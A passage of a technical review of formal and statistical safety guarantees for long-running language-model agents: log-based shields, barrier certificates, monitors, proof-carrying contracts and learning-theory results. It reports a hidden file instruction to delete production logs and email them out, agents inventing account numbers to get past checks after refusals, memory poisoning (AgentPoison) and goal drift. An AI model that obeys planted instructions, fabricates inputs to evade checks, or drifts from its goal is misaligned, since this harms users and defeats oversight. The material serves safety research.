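Each state-action pair has its own row of transition probabilities. Estimating a row from logs is difficult because early outcomes in a run affect which rows the agent visits later, so the number of visits to a row is not independent of the outcomes there. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number n for each row before looking at the logs and use only the first n outcomes. If a row has fewer than n outcomes, they treat its probabilities as completely unknown, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

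Suppose a row has k possible outcomes, there are R rows to estimate, and δ is the acceptable chance that any of the estimates is too far off. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated row is within a distance β of the truth, where

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) )

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. Moving 1% of probability from one outcome to another changes two entries by 1% each, so it counts as 2%. The true row can therefore put at most β/2 more probability on the riskiest outcome than the estimate does. At every step, the worst-case recursion moves up to that much probability from the least risky outcomes to the riskiest.

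This example uses the endless version of the file agent and assumes that 4,000 logged steps from each of Normal and Elevated match the true table exactly. With δ = 0.05, β is 0.052 for Elevated, so the recursion raises the chance of harm there from 1% to 3.6%. It also raises the Normal-to-Elevated transition probability from 10% to 12.3%. The resulting bound over ten steps is 4.2%, while the true risk is 1.0%.

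That bound depends on knowing that the agent can't go directly from Normal to Harm. If engineers couldn't rule this out, the same logs would give a bound of 24%, even though they contain no such move. Engineers can list extra outcomes without invalidating the guarantee, though doing so can loosen the bound. If they leave out a possible outcome, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Choosing which actions to forbid

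The program that builds the shield starts by permitting everything and computes the bound. If the bound exceeds the risk budget, the program forbids one action in one state and recomputes the bound. It favors removals that lower the risk a lot and would rarely affect a typical agent working towards the goal. It also tries to keep the goal reachable. The process always ends with a shield that meets the budget, because an agent that can only halt has zero risk. The shield may forbid more than necessary.

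The same data can be used here both to choose a shield and to certify it, although this would normally be suspect. The confidence sets cover all rows at once, so if they contain the true probabilities, the bound holds for every possible shield, including the one the program picks.

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid where they could calculate the true risk. The grid has a 3 × 3 unsafe block in the middle, and the start and goal are in opposite corners. Each move slips with probability 0.16, and a run lasts at most 16 steps. Without a shield, the most dangerous controller reaches the block almost every time. Baheri and Wei built a shield from 12,000 logged runs with a risk budget of 10%. The certified bound on the risk was 7.2%, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. An adversary that always made the most dangerous permitted move reached the block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs.

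The 95% confidence level accounts for randomness in which logs were sampled, so they also drew 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes and built a new shield from each.

| Logged runs per dataset | Average certified bound | Average true worst-case risk | Datasets where the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.6% | 0.2% | 100 of 100 |
| 12,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% | 100 of 100 |

The true risk rises with more data because tighter estimates let the program permit more actions. Even with 12,000 runs, the shield in the first test forbade about half of all state-action pairs. It would have forbidden about a quarter if the method could use every logged outcome instead of discarding the surplus.

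### A hazard that never appears in the logs

The second environment is a file-system sandbox whose state consists of four facts: whether the agent is in the protected directory, has write permission, has confirmation from the user, and has already issued a destructive call. With six actions, this makes 96 state-action pairs. The agent's job is to make an authorised change to a production file after getting confirmation. It can do harm by giving itself write permission in production before confirmation and then writing or deleting. It can also do harm by deleting something elsewhere and then using the send tool. Runs end after ten executed calls.

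Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never took either harmful route. They then built five shields from these logs and repeated the comparison with 200 random seeds.

| Shield | Certified bound | Risk with an adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
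| Forbids anything seen fewer than ten times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Worst case over the confidence sets | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

A competent agent succeeded in 99% of runs behind every shield, so ordinary testing would not have revealed that two of the shields were useless against an adversary. The first shield failed because it assigned zero probability to anything missing from the logs. The worst-case method treats an untried action as unknown and forbids it if any of its listed outcomes could lead to harm. The logs therefore need to cover normal work, but nobody has to cause an accident to collect data.

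### Language models behind the shield

Baheri and Wei then applied a shield built from the scripted agent's logs to language models, without refitting it. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings. Including the scripted agent, they ran seven controllers 150 times each. In 39 of the 150 runs, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

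| Controller | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The table gives the language models' results at the less random setting. None of the 1,050 shielded runs across all seven controllers had an unsafe outcome. Those runs alone show with 95% confidence that the average unsafe rate is below 0.29%. Without the shield, the hidden instruction succeeded in 31 of 39 attempts on the 7-billion-parameter model. With the shield, the software refused all 39 deletions and the model's success rate didn't change.

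The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded more often with the shield. It tended to give itself write permission before getting confirmation, and when the software refused and asked again, it went back for the confirmation. One can't predict this kind of response from the logs of unshielded agents. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives an example of two systems with identical unshielded logs, one of which stops after a refusal while the other proposes a new violation. The safety bound holds for both because it covers every permitted sequence of calls, but one can't tell from the logs how much useful work the agent will do.

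Shields have done worse on more realistic tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service experiment in which software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, the agents invented account numbers and other identifiers to get past the checks. The models in the sandbox couldn't do this because they replied with only the name of a tool. Real tool calls also include arguments, and if a shield ignores a false account number, its model omits one way an agent can cause harm.

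### Testing the Markov assumption

The facts used to describe each state should be chosen so that, given the current state and action, the previous state doesn't help predict the next one. Baheri and Wei tested this by comparing what happened after different previous states for each state-action pair. They found no significant dependence on the previous state in any of the pairs with enough data, 160 on the grid and 15 in the sandbox. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test found a dependence in 4 of 7 pairs, which shows that it can detect a missing fact.

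The test can also miss a problem, because it covers only rows that the agent visited and looks back only one step. When Baheri and Wei added the previous action to the comparison, no row on the grid had enough data left to test. A setting that someone changed thirty calls ago could still affect the next outcome without the test detecting it. They conclude that the test can refute a choice of facts but cannot certify one. This is a greater concern for an agent that runs for months, since its surroundings have more time to change in ways that the facts don't record.

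### What a longer horizon costs

Each step of the worst-case recursion can add an error of up to β to the bound. If the logs cover all the relevant rows, β shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of logged runs. Over a horizon of T steps, the gap between the bound and the true worst-case risk is therefore at most proportional to T/√M. To keep the same limit on the gap over a horizon ten times as long, a developer needs about a hundred times as many logged runs.

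The file agent follows this pattern closely.

| Steps | Logged outcomes per state | True risk | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 10.4% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 400,000 | 10.4% | 13.2% |

An agent that makes one call a minute makes about 526,000 calls in a year. If 4,000 logged runs are enough for ten calls, keeping the gap within the same limit for a year would take about 11 trillion runs. This estimate is pessimistic because the T/√M formula is only an upper bound. On the grid, the gap shrank faster than the formula requires as the logs grew. If that rate held generally, a horizon ten times as long would need about 27 times as many logs, and a year-long guarantee would still need far too many.

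More logs don't fix errors in the Markov assumption. Suppose that transcripts with the same facts can lead to next-state probabilities that differ by a distance of up to η. Baheri and Wei prove that allowing for this adds at most Tη/2 to the bound. If η is 0.01, which means moving half a percentage point of probability from one outcome to another, the addition is:

- up to 5 percentage points at T = 10, which is the entire risk budget in the sandbox
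- up to 50 points at T = 100
- up to 100 points at T = 200, where the bound no longer guarantees anything

The tests can't show that η is as small as 0.01. The largest difference measured in the sandbox was 0.08, and random variation alone could produce one of 0.20, so an engineer has to declare a value for η and defend it by other means.

A bound that stays at exactly zero however long the recursion runs avoids both problems. The shield then keeps the agent in an absorbing set of safe states, even if the probabilities depend on the transcript. The sandbox bounds are zero to two decimal places over ten steps, which doesn't show whether they are exactly zero or would stay there over more steps. A guarantee for unlimited steps would rest on the list of outcomes rather than the logs, so a single missing outcome could invalidate it.

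When the bound isn't zero, repeating a certified task also adds risk. If each task has a 5% chance of harm, the chance of harm in at least one of 20 independent tasks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Keeping the total below 5% would require a bound of about 0.26% per task. The 64% is still a valid upper limit if the agent carries notes from one task to the next, because the theorem covers agents with memory. But every task has to begin in the certified starting state. An agent that finishes one task with write permission still on begins the next in a different state, where the risk may be higher. The 95% confidence doesn't fall with each task, because all 20 bounds use the same logs and all of them hold if the confidence sets are right.

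Ray finds a similar drawback when the shield relies on a fallible judge, such as a language model that decides whether an email contains private information. One way to keep the risk below 5% over 1,000 steps is to divide the 5% evenly among the steps, which means calibrating the judge to miss no more than one violation in 20,000. Calibrating on complete runs avoids this division, but it requires a sample of complete runs that resemble the one to be certified, and an agent that never stops produces none.

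### Predicting risk from past runs

The ten calls in the sandbox are typical of the field. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies available by May 2026 and found that monitors that act while an agent runs provide guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. Systems that verify whole plans handled plans of 5 to 30 actions.

Wang and Wei (2025) tested *ProbGuard*, one of the monitors in the review, on simulated household tasks. It also reduces each run to yes-or-no facts, but it learns one Markov chain for the agent and its surroundings together. During a run, it looks up the current state and computes the chance that the agent will stay safe. If this chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds to its prompt a warning that the agent can ignore.

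| Response | Threshold | Unsafe rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The warning did better on both measures than stopping the agent at the 50% threshold. These improvements are large, but they are experimental results, not certified bounds. Wang and Wei used 30 runs per model for the household agents, but they calculate that estimating the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs per model.

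Learning the agent's behaviour can give a more realistic prediction than assuming the worst, but the prediction then depends on that agent, so a new language model needs a new Markov chain. A malicious note in memory can also break the Markov property, as it could for the file agent. Wang and Wei name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to their results. The guarantee from more runs would not cover a poor choice of facts.

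ProbGuard's basic calculation gives the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state, with no limit on the number of steps. This makes sense for household tasks, which end. The household models include one imaginary observation of every transition that the domain rules allow, so that unseen transitions are not treated as impossible. For an agent that never finishes, these added observations could mean that no set of safe states is impossible to leave. The predicted chance of staying safe would then be zero from every state, and the monitor would stop the agent immediately. A rolling fixed horizon would avoid this, but each prediction would cover only the next few steps.

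Dantas and colleagues recommend monitors of this kind for early warning, citing a 15.84-second warning without false alarms in simulated driving. The driving software was not a language-model agent. The 15.84-second warning was the best result from seven scenarios, and the same threshold gave less than a second of warning in three others. A stricter threshold gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning but also raised an alarm in every safe test scenario.

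### Checking a workflow before deployment

Some developers fix the order of an agent's steps in advance as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a language-model call, a tool call or a human review, and the arrows show which steps can follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks such graphs before the agent runs.

Suppose a workflow must never send an email without human review. The program turns this rule into a small state machine that records whether a review has happened. It then explores every reachable combination of a node in the graph and a state of the machine, and reports any path that breaks the rule. A graph with 12 nodes and a rule with two states have at most 24 combinations, and a loop can only revisit those combinations, however many times it runs. The check needs no probabilities, and if it finds no violation, no run of any length breaks the rule.

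Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows they had written themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects, such as a step that led nowhere, and ten had no human review. The program also found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not exposed. On artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about a tenth of a second. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for this kind of checking as very weak because it comes from one study of a few small workflows.

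The guarantee covers only the order of the steps, so a workflow can send every email to a human reviewer and still produce a harmful email that the reviewer approves. The program identifies human steps in one popular framework by looking for "human" in their names, so a misleading name could hide a missing review. The guarantee also stops holding if the agent adds steps or changes the graph while running. Dantas and colleagues note that most deployed agents generate their plans as they go, and the method does not cover such agents.

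Software can also enforce rules on an agent that plans freely, by checking each action as the agent proposes it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes one such system, ContrAgent, whose supervision scales to long runs. It can require a particular next action and reject any other. But some rules set no deadline, such as one that every refund must eventually lead to a confirmation message. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding message when the session ends, and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send it. A persistent agent may never end its session, so it could leave a customer waiting indefinitely without failing the check.

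## Could a barrier certificate cover a language-model agent that never stops?

A supermartingale certificate V for a persistent language-model agent would bound the agent's risk for all time. It is easy to ensure that V is never negative. The conditions on starting states, unsafe states and V's expected value after one step become difficult as soon as someone tries to write down the agent's state.

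### What each condition would require

For the Markov property to hold, the state has to include the agent's transcript, its stored memory, and whatever in the outside world affects the results of its tool calls. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentPoison, an attack in which the attacker's entries make up less than 0.1% of the agent's memory or knowledge base. The entries leave the agent's ordinary behaviour unchanged and take effect only when it retrieves them. Two agents can therefore behave identically for months while one is much closer to harm, and V would have to be higher for that one.

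The limit on starting states is easy to check for a new agent with an empty memory. It is harder to check for an agent that has already run for months, because the starting state is whatever its memory holds now, including notes that nobody has read.

The unsafe set has to cover harm that builds up over many steps. In one of Lotfi and colleagues' examples, an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network repeatedly lowers the priority of public-safety traffic by a small amount. Each change passes its own check, but together they make the network miss a mandatory recovery deadline. The state therefore also has to include running totals and deadlines.

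The expected-value condition has to hold in every state the agent could reach, under transition probabilities that stay fixed or at least within a known range. Third-party tools may break this requirement. An email tool for agents, postmark-mcp, worked properly for fifteen releases, until an added line of code copied every outgoing email to an attacker. A certificate based on those fifteen releases would not have applied to the changed version. An operator can freeze the version of each tool, but the websites, inboxes and people the agent interacts with keep changing.

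### Why nobody can calculate the expected value

A language model with fixed weights and settings has a fixed probability for each possible output after a given transcript. A computer can calculate these probabilities for one transcript at a time, but a barrier certificate requires an inequality that holds for all transcripts. The programs that check neural certificates have proved such inequalities only for systems with a few dimensions.

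The alternative is to estimate probabilities from past runs. Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of safety checks, covering the user's intent, the state of the environment and the execution of each action. They want to bound the probability that all three layers work, and they explain why standard statistics doesn't provide such a bound:

- Each step of a run depends on earlier ones, so the steps aren't independent samples. Some statistical methods tolerate this, but no one has extended them to runs of varying length with several kinds of check.
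- Errors add up across layers. If each layer works with probability at least 99%, all three work with probability at least 97%. If each estimate might be one point too high, the bound drops to 94%.
- Layers that use the same language model tend to fail together. The bound is still valid, but it may be too loose to certify a system that is safe enough.
- Replacing the language model means estimating every probability again.

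They also blame token sampling, because it can produce different plans from the same instruction. A supermartingale can handle ordinary randomness like this. The difficulty is the dependence on context. Baheri and Wei avoid part of it by estimating only how the environment responds and allowing for any agent behind the shield.

All of these are bounds for a single plan or task, so even a perfectly estimated 97% would be useless over endless tasks.

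### Barrier functions for text and dialogue

Some researchers have applied barrier functions to language models anyway. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, prove a guarantee with no time limit for an idealised transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A classifier scores the toxicity of the last token in the text, and h is the distance between that score and a threshold. A filter adjusts the numerical representation of the first token to keep h above a chosen margin ε. It uses a function that grows without limit as h approaches ε, such as:

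V(h) = log( h / (h − ε) )

The filter makes V fall whenever h is below a target level, so h never drops below the lower of that target and its starting value. An earlier filter kept h from going negative but let it get arbitrarily close to zero.

Time in this model represents network depth, so an unlimited run means an unlimited number of layers, not an unlimited number of actions. The model also leaves out random sampling and assumes the filter can act continuously and with unlimited strength. Singh and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't apply to deployed language models. They tested the filter in simulations on a small transformer, where it kept the score further from the threshold.

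NBF-LLM works on whole conversations. According to *TRACE* (2026), it learns a neural barrier function from dialogues produced by four kinds of multi-turn attack on GPT-3.5-turbo. At each turn, it filters out messages that the barrier predicts would push the conversation into an unsafe region. To turn these learned predictions into a bound, someone would have to show that the barrier's conditions hold for every possible conversation, including attacks unlike those four.

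Proving safety for each turn separately also gives a weak guarantee over many turns, because the bound on the chance of staying safe shrinks exponentially with the number of turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this by grouping similar conversation states into modes. It bounds the chance of staying safe within a mode separately from the chance of moving safely between modes. In experiments, six language models were safer than their certified bounds guaranteed, but the bounds cover only a fixed number of turns.

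Agent Behavioral Contracts, a 2026 framework, applies to agents that use tools. According to Bensalem and colleagues, its contracts hold with at least a stated probability over windows of k steps, and it includes a theorem that bounds drift in the agent's behaviour. In tests, it detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that baselines without contracts missed. But an endless run has infinitely many windows, so the risk adds up. Limiting the average drift wouldn't prevent this, because a quantity that stays small on average can still eventually exceed any given threshold.

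The contracts also include automatic recovery after a violation. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) objects that if recovery means relaxing a threshold, an attacker can keep causing violations to loosen it further.

### Does the hazard fall as an agent keeps running?

If an agent's hazard never reaches zero, a guarantee with no time limit requires the hazard to fall fast enough that its sum over time is finite. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) applies the constant-hazard argument to agents, but counts safety-critical opportunities rather than turns. An agent that seldom has the chance to do harm may therefore run for a long time before it does any.

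The best data on hazard concern task failure, which is different from harm. METR, a research organisation, measures how AI agents' success depends on the time a human would need for the same task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that results on 170 tasks roughly fitted a constant chance of failure per human-minute. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. An agent should also succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the tests, the measured lengths were 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of about a quarter.

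Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which give the chance of succeeding at a task of length t as e^(−(t/s)^k). The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

Even with a falling hazard of this kind, the agent is certain to fail eventually, because the total hazard up to time t is (t/s)^k, which grows without limit for any positive k. The table starts from the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

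| Hazard | Success on tasks 10 times as long | 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 6.3% | 0.002% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 19.7% | 2.2% |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% |

The last row uses the type of curve that METR fits. With a slope of 1, its hazard is 1/(t + h), where h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is the same slowly falling hazard that made eventual harm certain in the report's first table.

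The hazard may not even fall within individual tasks. The curves compare different tasks, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 per minute and the other half 0.001. The average hazard starts at about 0.05, but after an hour nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average has fallen by 97%, to about 0.0013, although no task's hazard changed. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no log-logistic or Weibull curve of this kind, however well measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within every task.

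Zhao instead compared repeated runs of the same task. Two runs carry double the total hazard of one, so with a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a task of length t is as likely as succeeding once at a task of length 2t. The equivalent single task is shorter than 2t if the hazard rises during a task, and longer if it falls.

None of the models in METR's data showed a statistically clear fall in hazard. In the older of two data releases, the results for all five of the strongest models pointed to a rise. In the newer release, Zhao could test five strong models in the same way, using runs from separate batches, and the results for three of them pointed to a rise. The evidence for a rise disappeared when Zhao restricted the newer data to tasks with measured rather than estimated human times.

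These conclusions also assume that the first hour of a long task resembles a one-hour task. METR's data can't test this, because they don't include the same task at two lengths. The apparent rise could instead occur because tasks get harder for an AI agent faster than the time a human needs grows.

In longer runs, agents break down suddenly rather than declining steadily. In Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, and a run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to how full the model's context window was. A certificate would have to assign a high value to the states that lead to a meltdown, and nobody knows how to recognise those states.

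An agent can also lose track of its goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent whose goal has vanished from its later contexts from one that still has the goal but can no longer tell what the goal refers to. Summarising old context to save space can cause a similar loss, because the summary may silently omit a safety rule (*The Horizon Gap*).

Old context can also be dangerous. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models kept to their assigned goal under pressure in a simulated stock-trading task, but often drifted when given context from a weaker agent that had drifted. The same could happen to a persistent agent if its operator upgrades the model but keeps the old notes.

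*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared agents with and without memory on the same streams of email and found that those with memory committed more safety violations. But the mix of emails changed over time, so the totals don't show whether the hazard rises with longer use.

None of these studies shows a hazard that falls fast enough to have a finite sum. A hazard of exactly zero is a more promising basis for a guarantee with no time limit.

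### Blocking every path to harm

A shield can make the hazard zero by blocking every action that could ever lead to harm. The certificate V can then be 0 in every state the shielded agent can reach and 1 everywhere else. Every permitted action from a state with V = 0 leads to another such state, so the expected value stays at 0. In all other states V is at its maximum of 1, so it can't rise. With a = 0 and b = 1, the bound on the risk of ever doing harm is a/b = 0.

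Finding this shield requires knowing the possible outcomes of each action, but not their probabilities. A program forbids every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. If this leaves a state with no permitted actions, the program treats that state as unsafe too and repeats the process. When nothing more changes, the remaining states form an absorbing set. In Baheri and Wei's setup, one round is enough because every state keeps the HALT action. An agent meant to keep working also needs useful actions that stay inside the set.

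Baheri and Wei's sandbox certificate, which bounds the risk over ten calls at 0.00 to two decimal places, is probably of this kind. Their recursion assigns harm a nonzero probability whenever harm is among an action's listed outcomes, so the bound is exactly zero only if no sequence of permitted actions and listed outcomes leads to harm within ten calls. The shortest such sequence never repeats a state, and the sandbox has only 16 states besides harm and the final stop, so if harm is possible at all, it is possible within 16 calls. Running the recursion for 16 steps instead of 10 would show whether the certificate is of this kind, because a bound of exactly zero at 16 steps stays at zero forever.

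Rounding is unlikely to hide a real risk. With 4,000 logged outcomes for an action in a given state, the recursion adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of the worst listed outcome. A permitted action that could lead directly to harm would therefore raise the bound noticeably, unless the agent could rarely reach the state where that action was available. But a bound slightly above zero might not stay small, because an adversary that could keep returning to the start would have unlimited attempts, which would raise the bound to 100%.

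An exact zero depends only on which outcomes are possible, so it doesn't require the estimated probabilities, the 95% confidence level or most of the Markov assumption. The bound also holds if the agent's memory is poisoned, because it covers every choice the agent could make among the permitted actions.

The guarantee then depends mainly on the list of outcomes staying complete for as long as the agent runs. The software must also read the state correctly, and the agent must be able to act only through the shield. The postmark-mcp update would have broken such a guarantee immediately by adding an unlisted outcome.

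Blocking so much can also make an agent useless. That didn't happen in the sandbox, but a shield that blocked every possible path to harm might forbid email altogether, because almost any email could contain something damaging.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) replaces the table of permitted actions with proofs. The agent must submit a machine-checkable proof with each tool call, showing that the agreed rules will hold throughout the call, whatever the response. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid.

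In their example, an agent arranging a trip can commit at most €2,000, send a passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. When a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, no valid proof exists for that call, so the Airlock rejects it. The agent can still divide the budget freely between bookings, which would be hard to encode in a small table of states.

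The rules hold at the start and every permitted call preserves them, so they hold after any number of calls. Ciliberto and colleagues prove this for every agent, including malicious ones. People still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's isolation of the agent and the descriptions of what each tool does. The contract also has to prohibit the right things. Some rules depend on judgements, such as the hotel ratings that a language model produces from photos and reviews. Both parties agree to treat these ratings as true, so a bad hotel with misleading photos could satisfy the contract.

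The example contract expires after 30 days. An agent that never stops would eventually use up a fixed budget of €2,000, and could then comply with the contract only by spending nothing more. A monthly budget would let it keep spending, but its total spending would have no limit.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on several of these problems through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. The projects include "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic", led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about sequences of events, such as "the agent returns to Normal infinitely often". Another project, SAINT, led by Alessandro Abate at the University of Oxford, is about certifying AI agents in the world. Abate and Giacobbe also co-authored the completeness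 theorem for unlimited time described earlier.

In early 2024, ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme from May 2026, explains two changes to that plan. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

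The tools should still support certificates including supermartingales and barrier functions. But the emphasis is now more on verifying what AI agents produce, such as software, chip designs and control systems, than on verifying the agents themselves.

Verified software could still help with persistent agents, because a shield is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including in a crewed helicopter. The effort such proofs require has historically scaled badly with the size of the system, and the programme, which ends in late 2027, is betting that AI will change this by then.

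## Does a guarantee survive when the agent learns or changes itself?

The file agent's certificate depends on a table of transition probabilities, which reflects both the agent's policy and its surroundings. Learning changes the policy, so it may also change the table. Suppose an update makes the stopping version ask for extra permissions twice as often, so it moves from Normal to Elevated with probability 0.20 instead of 0.10 and stays in Normal with probability 0.75. The certificate's expected value one step after Normal is now 0.0315, above its value of 0.03 at Normal, so the certificate no longer holds. The true risk of ever doing harm rises from 2.4% to 4.8%, above the 3% bound.

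A change to the way an agent learns has the same effect. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that if a revised improvement mechanism selects future versions, guarantees for the old mechanism need to be checked again. Learning also carries its own risks. In robotics, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) lists exploration, resets and the testing of candidate policies, which a certificate for the final policy doesn't cover. Restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't undo physical damage the robot has caused.

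A certificate attached to the interface avoids much of this problem. A shield's bound covers every controller behind it, so the bound still holds after the controller is retrained. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a machine-checked safety core stayed unchanged across six releases of an agent system. The shield's bound no longer applies if an update can alter the shield or add a tool that bypasses it. A shield also requires engineers to list an action's outcomes in advance, which they can't do if the agent must discover what its actions do.

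### Mistakes that cannot be undone

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example of the danger. An agent has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is. The other moves it permanently to a state where it earns nothing. That state is a trap because the agent can never recover the long-term reward it has lost.

An agent that doesn't know whether action a or b leads to the trap can fall into it on its first choice. If it picks a with probability p, it falls in with probability p when a is the bad action and 1 − p when b is, so the risk is at least 50% in one of these cases. The agent can't reduce this risk by gathering data first, because it has no safe experiment to run.

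Learning theory usually measures performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best policy's. Most guarantees of low regret assume either that there are no traps or that someone regularly resets the agent. Kosoy notes that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments keep exploring, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Why guaranteed optimality leads to ruin

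*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even a much weaker requirement than low regret can be fatal to an agent. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. An agent in a trap meets this requirement easily, since nothing it does can increase its reward.

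Their theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal rewards forever. The proof first shows that the agent must try everything:

1. Take any action that the agent could try in some recurring situation, and suppose it tries the action only three times in its whole life.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the agent tries the action a fourth time, after which every reward is maximal forever. A computer could simulate this environment, so the guarantee of optimality covers it.
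3. The agent never makes the fourth attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the second, it passes up maximal rewards every time the situation recurs, and therefore never becomes optimal. This contradicts the guarantee.

The agent must therefore try the action infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to plans of any length by adding one action at a time.

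Suppose some plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time the agent carries it out in a recurring situation. The chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

The agent can avoid destroying itself only if it eventually loses the opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent that can't destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act. The theorem also holds for other events, including entry into the unsafe set. Losing the opportunity to enter that set may be desirable, and a shield that blocks every path to harm removes the opportunity from the start.

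An agent that weighs what it could lose by exploring can stop exploring before it is ruined. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. An unfamiliar action gives 0 at first and may start giving 1 at some unknown step, with a 50% chance that it never does. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the unfamiliar action once at the beginning raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts giving 1 at step 5,000, the agent will miss that reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

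The theorem applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent that already knows wiping a server won't bring endless rewards doesn't need to test this. The practical difficulty is giving the agent enough of this knowledge before it acts.

### Cosmic rays and asymptotic safety

Cohen makes a separate argument in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* about agents that learn what people want from observations. Even a correctly designed agent of this kind can presumably learn almost any set of values from suitable evidence, so some finite sequence of observations would convince it that every human would be better off dead. Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in computer memory, and there is a tiny but positive probability that they produce exactly that sequence. So nobody can prove that the agent is safe for its entire life with probability 1.

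The agent may still be asymptotically safe, meaning that it behaves safely in the long run. Over time, the share of bits flipped by cosmic rays settles at a very low level, which a competent learner should be able to handle. Cohen is willing to accept this risk, but asks whether we could aim for a formal guarantee stronger than asymptotic safety.

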